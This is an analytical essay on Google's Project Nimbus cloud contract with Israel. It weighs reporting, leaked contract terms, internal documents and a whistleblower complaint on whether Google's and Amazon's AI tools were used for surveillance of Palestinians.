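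The US border agency's choice of Google Cloud for its surveillance-tower images is better evidence, because surveillance cameras in Hebron produce similar images. A resident told The Washington Post that his part of the city had a camera about every 300 feet. Cameras that close together record far more footage than soldiers could watch.

The army already had surveillance software. Its brochure advertised cameras with "sophisticated analytics" that could flag suspicious activity and track the movement of wanted people. Google's tools might have added little to a system like that, but they could have been more useful to units without one, or for searching stored footage. Rented storage and computing power could also help the army expand what it already had.

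Newberry also told Bloomberg that Google does not make general-purpose face recognition commercially available. This is a good answer to the concern that Nimbus came with a ready-made version of Blue Wolf, but it does not address object tracking, storage, or customers who run their own recognition software on Google's machines. Gabriel Schubiner, a Google AI researcher who helped lead the protests, objected to the idea that cloud technology is neutral when the customer is an army.

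Schubiner's objection would apply to almost any cloud company with a military customer, but some critics of Nimbus use a narrower standard. EFF holds that the misuse of general-purpose technology should not by itself make a company liable. It objects when a company intentionally provides specific services that facilitate abuse, or deliberately ignores how customers use its products. By that standard, the training materials are weak evidence against Google, because they describe general-purpose tools that Google sells worldwide. Evidence that Google had adapted a tool for an Israeli security agency would be much stronger.

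### Whether Google could detect or stop such use

A Google employee told The Intercept that the company had "no technical capacity to monitor" how customers use its cloud. Edge deployment would make monitoring even harder. The contract also barred Google from denying service to a particular government body, even if it found out about a use it disliked. In their July 2022 text, the workers concluded that Google and Amazon had "signed away their rights" to act more ethically.

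Neither Newberry nor Erlingsson addressed monitoring in their statements. One anonymous employee's account is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The adjusted terms and Google's internal documents, which became public later, are a better test of it.

If the premise is true, the lack of evidence of misuse is less reassuring, since Google might not know about any misuse. A later EFF post, *Google and Amazon*, argued that in such circumstances "waiting for definitive proof" is wilful blindness. That is a reasonable argument for Google to investigate, or to refuse a contract it cannot supervise, but it does not make it more likely that a particular agency used a particular tool.

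### The appeal to Google's AI principles

Campaigners also argued that Nimbus broke Google's own promises. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In a video that Democracy Now! broadcast, a Palestinian employee asked why a company that promised to avoid unjust impacts from its AI would profit from a contract with Israel's government and military.

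Whether Nimbus broke the pledge depends on what counts as deploying AI. If the army uses a standard Google tool to analyze checkpoint footage, one could say the army deployed it and Google only sold it. Employees said Google took roughly this view. One told The Intercept that the company interpreted the principles so narrowly that they did not apply to the companies or governments buying its cloud services. Schubiner gave Democracy Now! a similar account. When Defense One asked how the principles fitted with Google's work for the Pentagon, a spokesperson replied that they allowed the military to use Google's technology "fairly broadly".

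This reading is defensible from the wording, but it makes the pledge weak. Google Cloud sells AI for other organisations to use, so a rule that doesn't cover what customers do would exclude most of the surveillance that Google's products could support. Chandravongsri asked Field whether Google would apply the principles or they were "just meaningless words".

Fortune (2026) reported that Google revised the principles in February 2025 and removed the explicit pledge from its website. Workers who object to Israel's current use of the contract can no longer quote that pledge as current policy, though the revision doesn't affect whether Google kept it during the first years of Nimbus. Workers may also find it harder to put pressure on the company. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had left tech workers with less influence than before.

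## What later evidence shows about Google's control and about actual use

In 2022, the claim that Google could not detect or stop surveillance under Nimbus relied mainly on one anonymous employee. Contract documents and internal Google papers that journalists have since published largely support the claim. There is much less evidence about what Israel has done with Google's tools, and the clearest report of surveillance through a Nimbus supplier involves Amazon.

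### Whose terms apply

Google has said that its own rules limit what Israel can do with Nimbus. In July 2024, a spokesperson told Wired that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries "who agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and linked to the public versions of both. Google Cloud's public terms forbid any "invasive" purpose, and uses that violate people's legal rights or can cause death or serious harm. If these terms applied to Nimbus, Google would have grounds to object to much surveillance.

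That December, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* drew on a 63-page overview of the contract from the Israeli government's public contracting portal. According to the overview, Israel had adjusted the companies' service agreements, and the adjusted terms were "the only terms that shall apply". The government could also "make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. Because the contract covered the whole catalogue, it is more likely that the tools in the training materials were available to Israel.

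A separate document covered the Nimbus marketplace, where government users can get other companies' software on Google's cloud. It prohibited any restrictions on those products, including "permitted use" rules, but that clause does not apply to Google's own tools.

The overview contradicts Google's claim that the public terms govern Nimbus. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had given employees a similar assurance in October 2024. When The Intercept asked about the discrepancy, Google spokesperson Atle Erlingsson replied that the company had been "very clear" about the contract and its terms, and added, "Nothing has changed." Erlingsson would not discuss the adjusted terms, and Israel's Finance Ministry told The Intercept that they were confidential. They may repeat some of Google's usual prohibitions, so the overview does not prove that Israel can do whatever it likes.

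Google had expected to have little say over the contract. In December 2020, one of its lawyers, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that if Google won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel would also be able to change the contract unilaterally.

### What Google expected to see

In May 2025, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* described a confidential report Google prepared in January 2021, three months before it won the tender. In the report, Google warned that its cloud could be linked to human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank". It expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its services. It also could not restrict what information the government, including the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet),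 moved to the cloud.

Customers could use the services for any purpose allowed by the law that applied to them, and Nimbus was under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction. Google would therefore struggle to stop a use that violated its policies but was legal in Israel. Face recognition at West Bank checkpoints might well be such a use, since the army treats it as ordinary security work.

Google had hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to vet the deal. The consultancy recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military, but The Intercept found it unclear how Google could have followed this advice under the contract. The consultancy also recommended getting additional assurances from Israel before going ahead, but it is not known whether Israel gave any.

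After winning the contract, Google prepared another internal report. It saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would violate the Acceptable Use Policy, reasoning that the government "should not be posting harmful content itself". Google was apparently thinking of content such as computer viruses and sexual imagery, so the policy is less reassuring about surveillance than the company's public statements suggest. If Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to Israel would prevail.

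The internal papers support Google's statement that Nimbus is not directed at classified workloads. Nimbus would carry unclassified work from the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named "Natrolite", would cover classified work. But this also means Google expected Shin Bet, a domestic security service, to be a customer, and unclassified records can still be useful for surveillance. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its role in Natrolite.

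Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from Israel that they could not share with the company. Some of them might therefore know more about military use than Google's management. However, the information may have mostly concerned threats to the cloud itself, since the team would also join government agencies in security drills.

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed parts of the documents, argued that Google could not do the periodic checks that human rights due diligence requires. The Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025) quotes him saying that Google seemed to be giving the military "a blank check". The stronger basis for that criticism is that Google agreed to a contract under which it could do little about any abuse it discovered. Limited visibility alone is a weak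 basis, because cloud customers of all kinds expect privacy.

Google declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the report. Its spokesperson, Denise Duffy-Parkes, sent a word-for-word copy of Erlingsson's earlier statement, including the words "Nothing has changed".

### What the contract prevents Google from doing

Documents that emerged in October 2025 suggest that Google did not negotiate better terms before signing than the January 2021 report had forecast. *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) draws on leaked papers from Israel's Finance Ministry. The papers included a finalised version of the contract, according to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republished an account of the same investigation.

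Under the deal, neither company can suspend Israel's access, even if it finds that Israel has violated its terms of service. Israel can use any service in any way that its own law permits, as long as it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cut off access would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. Israeli officials wanted these controls because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists would push the companies to withdraw over human rights abuses. No Tech for Apartheid has been applying this kind of pressure since 2021.

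The same papers describe a "winking mechanism" for when a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. Within 24 hours, the company would pay Israel between 1,000 and 9,999 shekels, with the amount corresponding to the foreign country's telephone dialling code. If the order prevented even this signal, the company would pay 100,000 shekels. The mechanism could alert Israel to a foreign investigation, but it does not affect Google's ability to supervise Israel. Neither company told Davies and Abraham whether it had ever used the code.

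Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". It repeated that nothing had changed and called the reporting "yet another attempt to falsely imply otherwise". It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, although answering would have been the most direct way to correct any mistakes in the reporting.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defense from some cloud and AI services after confirming reports that the military had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A cloud company can evidently learn something about misuse if it investigates, though Microsoft investigated only after journalists had told it where to look. Google might be able to investigate too, but it could not cut off services in the same way without breaching the Nimbus contract.

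### EFF's unanswered questions

Google has had other chances to explain what it knows. In September 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked the company in a letter, *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus* (2024), which ministries and agencies had access, what due diligence Google had done, and what reports of human rights violations it had received. EFF wanted answers by 1 November 2024.

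In April 2026, EFF reported that Google had repeatedly promised to respond but had not answered the questions. Amazon had ignored EFF's letters. Confidentiality might prevent Google from naming customers, but EFF had allowed for this by asking the company to confirm any such limits. Google's silence makes its assurances harder to trust but isn't evidence of misuse. EFF conceded that conclusive public evidence had "not yet emerged for all the companies".

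### Reports of Google's technology in military use

Reports about Israel's use of American technology cover several companies and products, and some have nothing to do with Nimbus.

| Report | Vendor and product | Under Nimbus? | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the Ministry of Defense, March 2024 | Google, consulting | Apparently | Internal Google document |
| Face recognition in Gaza, reported March 2024 | Google, Google Photos | No | Unnamed Israeli officers |
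| Storage of surveillance data, reported August 2024 | Amazon, cloud storage | Unclear | Investigation by Israeli media |
| AI access for the ministry and army, 2023–2024 | Google, Vertex and Gemini | Probably | Internal Google documents |
| Analysis of aerial footage, July 2024 | Google, Gemini | Unclear | Whistleblower complaint with internal documents |
| Upload of 3.5 million photographs, early 2024 | Amazon, Rekognition | Reportedly | Leaked documents and military sources |

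Time magazine made the consulting deal public after obtaining an internal company document. Kerr (2024), in *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’*, reported for NPR that the document showed the ministry contracting with Google as recently as March 2024. This is good evidence that the military was a direct customer during the war in Gaza. But the ministry could have wanted Google's advice for anything from moving payroll records to analysing intelligence. Google responded with much the same statement about sensitive workloads that it had used since 2022.

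The evidence of surveillance is more direct for Google Photos, which anyone can use for free. In March 2024, The New York Times reported that Israeli officers had used it for face recognition in Gaza, alongside software from the Israeli company Corsight. PetaPixel's *Israel's Vast Facial Recognition Program in Gaza Exposed* (2024) reports that the officers uploaded a database of known people and used Google's search function to identify individuals. An Israeli official told the Times that Google Photos worked better than the alternatives.

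Google spokesperson Joshua Cruz said that Google Photos groups similar faces and "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That is accurate, but the officers had supplied the identities. According to The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*, Cruz would not say how this use was compatible with the product's rules against causing serious harm.

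No Tech for Apartheid argued that the episode showed the Israeli military would use "any technology made available to them". One product is not enough evidence for a claim that broad, but the episode makes it more plausible that the military would use Nimbus for surveillance if a Nimbus tool suited its needs. It also shows that cancelling Nimbus would not by itself have stopped the military from using Google's face recognition.

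In August 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that military intelligence was using Amazon's cloud for mass surveillance. Data Center Dynamics' *Investigation confirms IDF uses AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure* describes stored data that included billions of audio files. The army was also buying AI tools from Google and Microsoft for military purposes, but the surveillance finding was about Amazon.

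In January 2025, The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack* used internal documents to show that the Ministry of Defense urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex in the weeks after 7 October 2023. Vertex is a Google service that lets customers apply AI to their own data. An employee warned that if Google did not provide more access quickly, the military would turn to Amazon. In November 2024, another employee requested access to Gemini for the army, which wanted to build an assistant that could process documents and audio.

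If the ministry wanted to expand its use of Vertex, it was presumably already using the service. This is stronger evidence of use than the 2022 training materials, which showed only that the tools were available. But the documents do not show what the ministry did with Vertex, and The Washington Post noted that Google's AI could also automate office work far from the front. For example, an assistant that processes audio could transcribe either meetings or intercepted calls.

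In early 2024, Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, gave a stronger hint, telling a conference that thanks to the Nimbus cloud, "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting". Portnoy was well placed to know, but declined to elaborate and did not name a product or say whether Google or Amazon had supplied it.

### The whistleblower complaint about drone footage

A former Google employee's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission contains the most specific allegation about Google's AI. The Washington Post reviewed the complaint and its supporting documents for *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). In July 2024, someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google's support staff to help make Gemini more reliable at identifying objects in aerial video, including drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers.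 The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company described in the complaint as an army contractor.

Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself. The complaint alleges that this help broke Google's AI principles, which then still included the pledges about weapons and surveillance. It alleges that Google had therefore misled investors.

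Google replied that it had given only standard help-desk information. It said the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which made "any meaningful usage of AI impossible". The spending suggests a trial rather than a large operation, but "impossible" is too strong. The Washington Post noted that Google's separate video service tracked objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and for 15 cents a minute after that. At that price, $200 would pay for more than 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance. Gemini has its own prices, so the comparison is rough.

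The complaint also claims the work was connected to Gaza, but cites no specific evidence. Soldiers and armoured vehicles are military objects, so the request looks closer to battlefield analysis than surveillance of civilians. Still, the request is the best evidence that someone working with the Israeli army tried to use Google's AI to find people in video.

The case also gives some idea of how much Google can see. Google learned about the footage because the customer asked for help, and it could look up the account's spending. It might have learned nothing about the customer's purpose if the customer had never had a problem, or had run a downloaded model on a local device.

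### Amazon and the 3.5 million photographs

On 16 November 2026, The Guardian published an investigation into the army's use of Amazon's cloud. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, an army department called Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. It wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. Unlike Google's Cloud Vision, Rekognition can match faces to identify people.

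The Israeli army had been photographing Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza, including people displaced by airstrikes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* described a system that compared photographs with military databases to identify people and flag suspected militants. It also reported that Israel had moved sensitive military data to Amazon under Nimbus.

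It is less clear how far the project got. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army had used Rekognition early in the war to look for hostages and suspected militants, and that the documents pointed to "facial recognition experiments". But BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a summary of coverage in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, said it was unclear whether the system ever became operational. Both accounts could be true if the army ran searches or trials without putting the whole system into regular service.

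The Israeli news site ynet pointed out that the published investigation did not show the documents, so outsiders cannot easily check the evidence. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds that the documents do not link Rekognition's results to any particular arrest or detention. They also do not show what accuracy thresholds the army used or whether people reviewed the matches. In *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, written for the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, Truzman (2026) complained that The Guardian had not told readers what the tool can and cannot do. These gaps affect how much harm one can attribute to Rekognition, but they do not cast doubt on whether the photos were uploaded.

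The army told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss contracts or services connected with its operations. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded that it had no "visibility" into customers' workloads. That may be true of the photographs themselves, but Rolling Stone had reportedly notified Amazon about the upload and its purpose, so Amazon may have known what the customer planned to do with them.

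The disclosure supports part of the campaign's argument about Google. The army apparently brought surveillance data to a Nimbus supplier and tried a standard commercial tool on it. Google agreed to similar contract terms, so it would have had little power to refuse a comparable project. But Google doesn't sell general-purpose face recognition in its cloud, which gave the army a good reason to choose Amazon for this work. The upload is therefore not evidence that the army used Cloud Vision or AutoML on Palestinians' faces.

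Some coverage has blurred this difference. Dominican Republic Post's *How Silicon Valley became central to Israel's war on Palestinians* (2026), republished from Al Jazeera, says that both Google and Amazon have provided the military with "advanced facial recognition" under Nimbus. That description fits Amazon's Rekognition, but officers reportedly used Google Photos to recognise faces in Gaza, and Google Photos is not part of the contract.
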